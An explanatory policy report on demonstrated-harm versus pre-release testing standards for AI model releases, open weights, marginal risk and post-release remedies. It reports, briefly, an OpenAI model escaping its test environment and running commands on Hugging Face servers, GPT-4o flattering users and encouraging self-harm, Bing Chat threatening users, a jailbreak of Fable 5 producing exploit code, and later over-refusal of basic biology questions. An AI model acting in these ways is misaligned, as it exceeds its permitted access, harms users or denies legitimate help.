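# Demonstrated-harm standards for AI model releases, and whether harm can be remedied after release

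## What is the dispute, and what does releasing a model mean?

A demonstrated-harm standard lets a government restrict the release of an AI model only after someone has shown harm from that model or similar ones. A pre-release evidence standard instead requires evidence about a model's dangers before its release. Other industries have both kinds of rule. Regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and they order carmakers to recall cars after a defect appears on the road.

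Unlike many other products, an AI model cannot be recalled once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Evidence of harm from such a model may therefore come too late for restrictions to do much. Supporters of waiting for that evidence reply that premature rules stifle competition and drive innovation abroad, and that people defending against attacks need strong models too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued publicly with much of the technology industry over this in July 2026.

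### Who holds the weights

A trained AI model is, for practical purposes, a very large file of numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the model gives useful answers to requests. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research. Copying the finished file costs almost nothing by comparison. Anyone with a copy can run the model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on new examples. One user might fine-tune it to improve medical note-taking, while another might do so to remove its safeguards, the measures that stop it from helping with harmful tasks.

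Some developers give outsiders no access to a model, some offer it through a chat application or a programming interface, and a few publish the weights together with the training data and code. The important distinction for this report is whether outsiders can obtain the weights. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send requests to it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. People often loosely call such models "open source", but most developers don't release their training code and data, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

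A developer can release a model's weights for download and also offer the model as a hosted service. Most of the leading Chinese open-weight models are available both ways, as Mike Masnick notes in Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). If the developer later regrets the release, it can shut down its own service, but the downloaded copies will keep working.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare OpenAI's options after two of its releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month.

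The same difference runs through nearly everything a provider might want to do on the day after release:

| Aim | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the model | The provider switches it off or restores an earlier version | The provider stops offering it; existing copies still run |
| Fix a flaw | The fix reaches every user | The provider publishes a new version; users choose whether to adopt it |
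| Block harmful requests | Filters run on the provider's servers | The provider can supply filters; users can disable them |
| Notice misuse | The provider can monitor requests | The provider cannot see what happens on other people's machines |
| Exclude a user | The provider can check identities and close accounts | The provider has licence terms but no account to close |

Both columns need qualification. Attackers still get past the safeguards of hosted models at a high rate, and thieves could steal the weights, although the *International AI Safety Report* had identified no confirmed public case as of December 2025. For open models, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the largest take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so the risk of misuse at the frontier lies mostly with well-resourced actors.

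A developer can publish a hosted model's weights at any time, but it cannot take them back afterward. Governments cannot undo the release either, though they can force a hosted model offline because the developer runs it. In June 2026, US export controls forced two of Anthropic's hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for nearly three weeks, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

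### The letter and the reply

The July exchange began with the release of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI that came close to the best American models. Officials in Washington were weighing restrictions on such models. On July 24, Nvidia, Microsoft and many other companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By early August, 235 companies had signed, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

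The signatories want the government to widen access to computing power, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also ask policymakers not to treat distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as theft in itself.

In a passage about security, Microsoft and the other signatories argue that a wide community can examine an open model. They say this openness allows for benchmarking, red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points), and protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" rather than an assumption that closed systems are safer. They do not say that rules must wait until harm has occurred. They also do not explain how much harm would be enough, who would have to show it, or whether a laboratory test could count as showing it. The passage can be read as supporting a strict demonstrated-harm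 standard, but its wording does not require one.

The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because once released they are "beyond the original developer's control", and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that attackers already use advanced AI, that defenders need models of comparable strength, and that many teams working in the open can find and repair vulnerabilities. This is a reasonable case against prohibiting open models as a class. It is a weaker answer when a particular model's capabilities turn out to be dangerous a month after release, because an attacker has no reason to install the repaired version.

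Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on July 27 in a statement on the company's website. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weight models would be misdirected because the people who plan cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. His larger fear, that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, does not depend on open weights. But they are part of why he fears misuse, because guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply to open models and released weights "cannot be withdrawn".

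Amodei asks for three measures: tighter controls on chips going to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing before release. The tests would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions). Amodei thinks the tests should settle whether open models add to the danger.

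Both sides oppose a ban, accept that a developer loses control of published weights, and credit open models with widening access, strengthening competition and giving customers more control. They disagree about whether wide access favours defenders. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to favour attackers. His example is biology, where he says a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while building a defence against it would take years even in the best case. Amodei also demands compulsory testing, which the letter leaves out.

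Despite that silence, two of the most prominent signatories accept some rules that apply before harm occurs. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had proposed an American-led standards body on July 14. It would test frontier models from any country, open or closed, for dangerous capabilities and for safeguards that users can bypass, according to PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*. Two days later, Axios reported in *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that Hassabis, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman all wanted outside scrutiny of frontier models before release. OpenAI has also asked Congress for mandatory rules, including a requirement that models pass evaluations before deployment, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*.

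Both sides stand to gain from the policies they recommend. Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, and Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), listed it among the companies that get more business when there are more models. Replit builds its products on other companies' models, and its president told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that it would welcome cheaper ones. Anthropic earns its money by selling access to models that only it holds. It has published no open-weight model, and was preparing to sell shares to the public after being valued at $965 billion in May. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump White House on AI, was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei conceded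 that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been the goal.

These interests only roughly predict positions. Google and OpenAI signed even though they sell mostly hosted models. Forlini suspects that OpenAI worries about the government deciding which models companies may offer. Conversely, Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, which recommends more cautious release thresholds for open-weight models than for hosted ones. A commercial motive is a reason to check an argument carefully, but it doesn't affect whether released weights can be recalled.

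### Four moments and three questions

A government can demand evidence about a model at four moments.

1. Before training, when there is no model yet and the evidence has to come from plans, forecasts and earlier models.
2. Before release, when the developer can test the finished model and still holds the only copies.
3. At the first signs of trouble after release, such as a reported incident or a pattern of suspicious use.
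4. After harm has been shown.

Amodei demands testing before release. Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework* (2026), also covers the first signs of trouble by giving developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights. The industry letter seems to place restrictions after harm has been shown, though its praise of evaluation and red teaming is compatible with earlier tests. Neither document includes a requirement for evidence before training. A separate appeal of July 28 comes closer. In it, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei, asked the US government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, which involves building models as well as releasing them.

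Timing matters more when regulating open-weight models than hosted ones. A regulator who waits for the first signs of trouble can still have a hosted model changed or withdrawn, but most of those options end on release day for an open-weight model. This is why *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) emphasizes what developers do before release. Governments can block an open-weight release but cannot reverse it, so they could only partly apply Amodei's June proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to have the release of an unsafe model "blocked or reversed", as with aircraft.

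People often confuse the question of when evidence is due with the questions of who must produce it and what counts as evidence.

The dispute is also about who bears the burden of proof, meaning who must produce the evidence and loses if it is missing. Anthropic's framework puts most of this burden on large developers, defined by the computing power they use in training and by their revenue or research spending. They would test their own models and hire an independent evaluator, and an agency could bar a company that skipped these steps from deploying further models. But Anthropic also lists, as one possible check on the agency, a rule that it may act only by going to court, where the government would have to prove its case. Hassabis would give the testing to an industry-funded body under government supervision, modeled on the organization that oversees American stockbrokers, as Nguyen, Tabassi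 and Duffy describe. All of these arrangements could require evidence before release, but they would produce different outcomes when the evidence was thin. The signatories of the letter do not say who should bear the burden. If nobody has to prove anything before release, the burden falls in practice on whoever wants a restriction.

What counts as evidence is the least settled of the three. Amodei would accept test results that show a dangerous capability, even if no one has been harmed. "Demonstrated harm" suggests harm that has already happened, though the signatories do not define the term. Even detailed proposals are vague on this point. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that OpenAI's June proposal specified the override of state laws far more fully than its measurement methods or thresholds.

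People can combine answers to these questions in ways that the public dispute obscures. Amodei once argued for waiting, in a sense. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic judged the risks too unclear for binding rules and chose transparency so that evidence could accumulate and guide later laws. Amodei now thinks that evidence has arrived, above all in the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. He now backs a binding law that would not wait for harm from each new model. A supporter of the demonstrated-harm standard could take nearly the same approach, since harm from one model can count as demonstrated for the next similar model before its release.

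## What counts as demonstrated harm, and why ask for it before regulating?

"Demonstrated harm" can mean at least four things, and the meaning chosen determines which models a government could stop. Suppose a company has finished an open-weight model, and testers discover that it gives working help with a dangerous pathogen, including spotting and correcting a novice's laboratory mistakes. Nobody has used it to hurt anyone, and the company wants to publish the weights next week.

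### Four readings of one phrase

The table runs from the strictest reading to the loosest.

| Reading | What the government must show | Can it block the pathogen model? |
|---|---|---|
| Traced injury | This model has contributed to an actual injury | No, because there is no victim |
| Injury from similar models | A comparable model has contributed to an actual injury | Only if someone has already done harm with a comparable model |
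| Marginal risk | Release would add measurably to what people can already do | Yes, if novices get further with it than with existing models and the internet |
| Dangerous capability | Credible tests show that the model can give the help | Yes, as soon as the tests are in |

Before release, a government can almost never trace an injury to a model, because a model that no outsider has used will rarely have hurt anyone. Proof is also hard to get afterwards. Tse and colleagues point out that once a model's weights are public, the developer cannot attribute a particular misuse to its source, and users can strip out any hidden marks that would identify the model's output. Requiring a traced injury therefore demands proof that is hardest to get for models that nobody can recall.

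If harm from similar models counts as demonstrated harm, an accident with one model can justify restricting the next. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped their test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and had run commands on the live servers of Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing AI models. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), by Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics, a policy research group, recounts the incident. A regulator could cite that break-in when someone proposes to publish a model with the same skills. But the regulator would first have to define what makes two models similar, perhaps their scores on hacking tests or the way they were trained.

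The marginal-risk and dangerous-capability readings don't require anyone to have been harmed. They differ when a published model already gives equally good help with a pathogen. A new release then adds little risk, so a government that must show marginal risk has to allow it, while one that only has to show a dangerous capability can still step in.

People who call for evidence before regulation differ on what counts as demonstrated harm. In *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics* (2024), written for the US Commerce Department, Stout asks regulators to address tangible harms that follow from the observed effects of AI, and to leave speculative risks aside. Stout seems to require actual injuries, but also calls help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons an obvious subject for regulation, and so might well let officials act on the pathogen model. The Center for Democracy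 and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties group, told the same department in 2024 that policymakers first need evidence of "actual marginal risks". In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote a similar demand from Martin Casado, a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

### The case for waiting

Supporters of waiting argue first that predictions of harm are poor. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required AI companies to write safety commitments and keep them. He said regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. At the time, the evidence for the most feared harms was thin. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) complained that papers warning of AI-assisted biological attacks tended to cite one another, and that some cited sources that did not support the claim.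 The research institute RAND had teams play attackers planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable their plans were. OpenAI ran a similar study with GPT-4 and found mild improvements that were too small to be statistically significant. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is meaningless, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate.

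Those experiments used models that are now several generations old. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. The tests didn't show that the models would provide such help, but within about a year the reassuring results of early 2024 were no longer a reliable guide to new models.

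A lack of past harm can also be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before the 1986 launch that destroyed it, and Casper and colleagues note that those successes helped lead engineers to neglect warnings. They also cite damage to the ozone layer, which scientists predicted before anyone had detected it. The prediction prompted people to look for it.

The expert group that Newsom convened after the veto took a similar view in its 2025 report on frontier AI policy, arguing that policymakers can rely on modelling, analysis and historical experience as well as observed harm. It noted that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would cause enormous damage. This comparison fits some capabilities better than others. A bomb's effects follow directly from physics, but someone who learns about a pathogen from a model still needs a laboratory,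 materials and patience. CDT argues that these physical obstacles, more than a lack of information, stop most would-be attackers. Testing the model alone can therefore show that a danger exists without showing how large it is.

Supporters also worry that regulation may cause losses that no statistic records, such as a medical tool that a start-up never built. Stout expects heavy reporting duties to push small developers away from open work, or to make them keep projects secret until late in development. Open-source software gives some idea of what could be lost. CDT cites a Harvard Business School estimate that firms would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software without it. Restrictions can also prevent researchers from gathering evidence. Those who uncovered covert bias in language models against speakers of African American English could not run their full set of tests on GPT-4 because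 OpenAI had not published the weights.

Losses from not regulating can go unrecorded too. If a fraudster uses an untraceable model to cheat someone, the victim will not appear in any count of AI harms. The unrecorded losses from regulating depend on the rule. A ban on publishing a model prevents all its good uses as well as the bad ones. A duty to test and register the model is far less burdensome, at least for the companies that train the largest models. Casper and colleagues call the burden of such duties practically negligible. That conclusion is too hasty if the threshold covers small laboratories or universities, which is the case Stout has in mind.

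There is good evidence that real use shows which harms matter. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests barely changed, so a regulator who looked only at those scores would have missed the problem. In comments from 2024, Stout concludes that regulators should treat rule-making as a process of discovery, expecting to be wrong and revising as they learn. Stout's example is Google's Gemini, which produced historically inaccurate pictures of people soon after its launch. Google switched off the image feature to work on it.

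But Google could do so only because Gemini was a hosted model. Learning from mistakes works when somebody can correct them, and even CDT concedes that nobody can take back an open model.

Using a model does not automatically produce public evidence of harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft patched the product but, as Casper and colleagues note, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

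Early rules may also protect the leading companies. Economists have long known that firms can hurt competitors by lobbying for regulations that raise their rivals' costs, and Stout applies this to AI. Stout adds in the 2026 article that a ban on open-weight models would legally protect a small group of American firms from competition. This is a strong argument against a ban, but a weaker one against a testing duty that begins above a high spending threshold, because that duty would mostly burden the incumbents. The benefit of open-weight releases to competition is also uncertain. According to the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025), whether they increase or reduce market concentration was still a key gap in the evidence. CDT also acknowledges that Google strengthened its own position by giving away a browser and a mobile operating system. Anyone who asks for demonstrated harm before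 regulating AI should, for consistency, also ask for a demonstration that regulation would harm competition.

Finally, governments can punish misuse directly instead of regulating the model. Stout wants them to "police the APIs", the programming interfaces of hosted models. The company that runs an API sees new accounts, payments and suspicious query patterns long before a regulator could, so it can often prevent abuse most easily. This is a good reason to put duties on the providers of hosted models. When people can download a model's weights, the developer is the last party who can easily prevent misuse, and only before publishing them.

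CDT has a better answer for open models, which is to guard the points where people could use information to cause physical harm. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests, which protects against attackers whichever AI model they use, if any. Such defences deserve support however AI is regulated. It is unclear how far they can replace controls on model releases, because Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of them work against AI-related threats.

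### Marginal risk, and how it adds up

The most careful arguments for waiting concern marginal risk. Kapoor, the Stanford computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and others set out a procedure for analysing it in 2024, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes. For the pathogen model, an analyst would:

1. specify the threat, for example a lone attacker with some training in biology;
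2. work out how likely that attacker is to succeed without open models;
3. list the defences that already exist, such as DNA screening;
4. show what publishing the weights would add;
5. ask how hard it would be to defend against the addition;
6. state the assumptions and the uncertainty.

The approach keeps people from blaming a model for harm that someone could already do with information from any library. Kapoor and colleagues examined existing studies of cyberattacks, biological weapons and other misuse, and concluded that the research was "insufficient to effectively characterize the marginal risk" of open models. CDT quotes this conclusion in arguing that nobody has made an adequate case for restrictions. But a risk that researchers cannot characterize may be small or large, so whether the uncertainty counts for or against release depends on who bears the burden of proof.

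Analysts must also choose a baseline to compare the new model with. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available. AI companies are inconsistent about which they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, some have also written provisions that let them weaken their own protections if a competitor releases a similar model with weaker ones. This is understandable, because a company's own caution protects few people if an attacker can get the same help from a competitor's model.

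The trouble comes when everybody reasons this way in turn. Suppose each new release raises the risk of some catastrophe by 5% over the level its predecessor left behind. After one release the risk is 1.05 times the original, and after ten it is 1.05 multiplied by itself ten times:

1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

If each new model raises a risk by 5% over the model before it, the risk is 63% higher after ten releases and has more than doubled after fifteen. A regulator who blocks any model that adds more than 10% would approve all of these models if each were compared with its immediate predecessor. The second model would already fail if the comparison were with the world before the first release, because two increases of 5% compound to 10.25%. The first *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "boiling frog" problem and recommends comparing marginal risk with a fixed standard to avoid it.

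The calculation shows that small increases in risk can add up, but not that they have. A 63% rise matters a great deal if the original chance of catastrophe was 1 in 100 a year, and much less if it was 1 in 10 million. If ten models are nearly identical, the last nine may add almost no risk, since an attacker needs only one. Defences can also improve between releases. If each release raises the risk by 5% but better screening and security cut it by 5%, the two effects nearly cancel, because 1.05 × 0.95 is 0.9975.

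The choice of baseline matters more when weights are open, because a published model stays available. If new models are compared with existing ones, every later comparison starts from a higher level of risk, so a model as dangerous as one already carelessly released can look harmless.

An exasperated forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares marginal-risk reasoning to excusing a badly run virus laboratory that has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic because the laboratory next door may be just as bad. The comparison works for two laboratories that can each cause a separate outbreak, but less well for two models that offer an attacker the same instructions. A regulator needs to know how much risk a release adds, to judge whether blocking it would help, and how far total risk has risen from a fixed starting point, to judge whether the series of releases as a whole has become intolerable.

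### Buytaert's test for blocking a release

Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing software Drupal and firmly supports open weights, has proposed a usable rule based on the marginal-risk reading. In *Responsibility follows control*, an essay written after the July letter and published on dri.es, Buytaert proposes that whoever controls each decision should be responsible for it. Model developers would answer for testing and release, the sites that distribute models for the integrity of the files, product builders for what their systems may do without human approval, and users for deliberate misuse. Governments already treat cars this way. Manufacturers must meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and bars can lose their licences.

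Blocking publication would be an exceptional step, for cases in which those other duties could not prevent a serious danger in time. Before taking it, a government should have clear evidence that the answer to both of these questions is yes:

- Would releasing the model make catastrophic harm much easier, compared with closed models and other tools that people can already use?
- Would blocking the release meaningfully reduce the danger, or would people simply get the same thing from another country or another website?

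"Catastrophic" here means mass casualties or comparably systemic harm, not fraud or ordinary abuse. As of July 2026, Buytaert had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this description, but thought one eventually would.

Although it comes from a defender of open weights, the test is much less permissive than one that requires actual injuries. If good laboratory results showed that the pathogen model makes an attack much easier, the government could stop publication the day before it was due.

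Buytaert counts closed models among the existing tools, which favours release more than it should. A closed model is less useful to an attacker than an open one that gives the same help, because the closed model's provider can notice the attacker's questions and shut the account. A fair comparison would give closed models less weight the better their safeguards work.

A single government can reasonably ask whether blocking a model's release would work, but the question causes problems when several governments each ask it separately. Suppose laboratories in three countries are about to publish similar models. Each government can truthfully say that its own ban would achieve little, so all three models come out, even though a joint ban might have worked.

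The test also defaults to publication when evidence is missing. The government needs clear evidence to act, but before release the developer has most of it. Although Buytaert makes developers responsible for testing, a developer that tests badly leaves the government without the evidence it needs.

### "Evidence-based" policy and its critics

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an evidence dilemma. AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly, and companies hold much of it privately. Governments risk entrenching ineffective measures if they act early and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The dilemma is sharpest for open-weight models, because a government that does not act before release cannot reverse the release later.

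During the debate over SB 1047, calls for "evidence-based AI policy" became common. Casper and colleagues accept that policy needs evidence, but object to requiring so much that nobody can act while it is being gathered. They liken recent statements about AI to older ones about tobacco and climate change. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer wrote that the science of global warming was too uncertain to justify drastic action. In 2024 Representative Zoe Lofgren and colleagues argued that current evidence did not justify the precautions in SB 1047.

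Sceptics of catastrophic AI risk ask for evidence in words similar to the tobacco industry's. This is a reason for suspicion, but their request can still be reasonable. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had already concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the industry was disputing harm that scientists had demonstrated. The sceptics are questioning harm that nobody has yet observed, and some of them have no product to protect.

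The paper's stronger argument is that waiting for evidence before regulating rewards the people best able to avoid producing it. Companies decide which incidents to disclose. Researchers study what is easy to measure, so they find crude prejudice in a model sooner than subtle prejudice. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were each among the 20 organizations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Most academic computer scientists have at some point been funded or employed by large technology companies. Lawyers also advise firms not to write down the dangers they discover, because a court may later read the documents.

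Casper and colleagues direct some of this criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Five of the 17 had undisclosed ties to companies that AI rules might affect. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not say what these were. Failing to disclose the ties was a real lapse, but it does not show whether the article's argument is wrong.

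Bommasani and co-authors want a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policy, meaning measures that are costly or hard to reverse. Rather than simply wait for that evidence, they want policy to help generate it through a registry, evaluations, red teaming, incident reporting, monitoring after release, and public investment in research on risk. Their critics largely agree with them on this, and mainly complain that the article gives regulators no definite role in these measures.

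### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because governments learn from them whether further rules are needed.

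The paper lists 15 measures of this type. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks themselves, commission independent assessments and report serious incidents. Whistleblowers would get legal protection. Courts could compare a company's safety records with those of its peers, which would give each company a reason to keep good records. In February 2025, the three researchers compared seven jurisdictions and found that the United States had fully adopted only one of the 15 measures, a government institute for AI whose future was in doubt.

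Some developers fear that such records will lead to stricter laws later. The paper argues that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, and that evidence-based policy should work this way. This is a convincing defense of publishing the facts, but it is less reassuring for a small developer who fears that a regulator will misread an alarming but preliminary test.

Process rules have a more serious limit when the weights are about to become public. Under the 15 measures, the maker of the pathogen model would have to test it, document the danger and perhaps inform the government. It could then publish the weights anyway, because the measures don't require anyone to act on the evidence.

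A trigger rule closes that gap by setting in advance which findings will lead to which restrictions. Bommasani and co-authors propose something similar, a blueprint that would match conditions, including "specific model capabilities" as well as demonstrated harms, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted at the time that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that AI safety researchers had been promoting. The researcher Holden Karnofsky gives one example. If a model could stand in for an expert adviser on producing biological weapons, its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice from it, and that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights. No developer could meet the second condition while offering the weights for download, so the commitment amounts to a ban on open release for a model that dangerous.

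Trigger rules appeal to people who disagree about how dangerous models will become. Someone who doubts that models will ever be dangerous enough to trigger a restriction can accept it because they expect it never to apply. If test results count as evidence, trigger rules also let regulators act on evidence without waiting for a catastrophe. Newsom's request for empirical evidence is then compatible with his statement that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before protecting the public.

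People agree less about who should write the triggers. Companies could adopt them voluntarily, governments could require companies to write their own and follow them, or governments could set them directly. Transformer argues for the second option, which SB 1047 also took, because companies tend to abandon voluntary promises under competition and nobody yet knows enough to put the details into law. It also argues for setting up the framework early. If lawmakers start only when a model meets a trigger, and then need another two years to pass a bill, the weights may have been public for most of that time.

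Trigger rules work best when tests produce clear results. The companies that could not rule out dangerous help from their models in 2025 had ambiguous results, and they released the models with extra safeguards. An open-weight developer with the same result can rely less on safeguards, because users can remove them from a downloaded model. The rule has to specify in advance whether a developer may publish a model after an inconclusive test.

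## What can still be done once a model is out?

In June 2026 the US government got a hosted model off the market in less than five hours. Once people have downloaded a model, governments and companies have only slower and less complete remedies.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, both running on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners working on defensive cybersecurity. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private firms spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method of bypassing safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

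Researchers at Amazon found a narrower method. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Anthropic received an export-control order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working for the company. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Willison, in a 2026 post also titled *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, recorded the cutoff with a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute. The last reply came at 9:57 p.m. and the first error at 9:59. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends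 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches conversations and blocks risky ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases and that blocked requests went to an older model, Opus 4.8. On June 26 the government let a set of American organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

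Nobody had shown that anyone used the bypass to cause harm. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic denied that one narrow jailbreak should be "cause for recalling a commercial model" that hundreds of millions of people could use. It argued that new releases would essentially stop if the whole industry followed that standard. Anthropic later tested eight other models, several of them much weaker, and found that all of them could write the same exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, the order fails the marginal-risk reading of demonstrated harm as well as the stricter ones. Only the dangerous-capability reading could justify it, and then only if finding a few simple flaws counts as dangerous. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the government's letter gave no reasons to check it against.

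Anthropic, which had already supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, also objected that the order had not come through a transparent process set out in law. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* similarly complained that officials had acted without formal tests or agreed thresholds. It also cited an Axios report that the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. After the launch, officials used export controls, which Congress had designed for something else, to get the pause they had sought. With OpenAI, they intervened before release, asking the company to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners at first, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

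The government could undo the June order after 18 days, whether or not it was a mistake, and Anthropic could change the model for every user at once. But the withdrawal forced companies that had built Fable 5 into their software to find every place where their systems called it. The new classifier also blocked more harmless requests, and some users complained after the return that the model refused basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a newsletter article. Withdrawing a model cannot take back what a user has already obtained, such as working attack code. A provider can search its records for such cases, and Anthropic had required Fable 5 conversations to be kept for 30 days partly for this purpose.

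### The remedies for published weights

If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on June 9, it could not have usefully complied with the June 12 order. Even where regulators can order a recall, as the EU can for general-purpose models, they can enforce it only against people they can find, which leaves only partial remedies.

| Remedy | Who must act | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
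| Publish a corrected version | The developer | Accidental harm among users who update | Every older copy |
| Revoke the licence | The developer, then the courts | Open use by identifiable companies | Anyone who ignores licences |
| Delist the model | Model-sharing sites | Easy downloads from well-known sites | Private copies, mirrors and derivatives |
| Bar cloud hosts | Governments and cloud companies | Use by people who must rent hardware | Private hardware and foreign hosts |
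| Impose export controls | Governments and exporters | Some transfers of chips and unpublished weights | Copies already abroad, and misuse at home |
| Prosecute users | Police and courts | Further crimes by offenders they identify | Offenders they cannot find or reach |
| Strengthen the targets | Software makers, DNA suppliers and others | Some attacks, whichever model the attacker uses | Targets that are slow or impossible to protect |

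Releasing a corrected version works when the user wants the correction. A clinic that learns its model gives unsafe advice will probably install the new version, but the developer may not know the clinic exists and so may be unable to notify it directly.

Licences have similar limits. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025), a study of how companies' choices shape misuse, calls usage terms "effectively unenforceable" once the weights are public. That is right for anonymous users, but large businesses do care about licences. InfoQ (2025) reported that Moonshot's licence for its earlier Kimi K2 model required companies with very large commercial deployments to credit the model to their users. Some developers have little to revoke. DeepSeek published its R1 model under the MIT licence, a standard permissive licence that doesn't ban harmful uses.

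Delisting, or removing a model from the sites that host it, has the best evidence of any remedy, though mostly from image models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models, said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimized for making child sexual abuse images and was removing 5 to 10 models a month. Those removals make people less likely to come across such models by chance, though anyone looking for one may still be able to get it easily.

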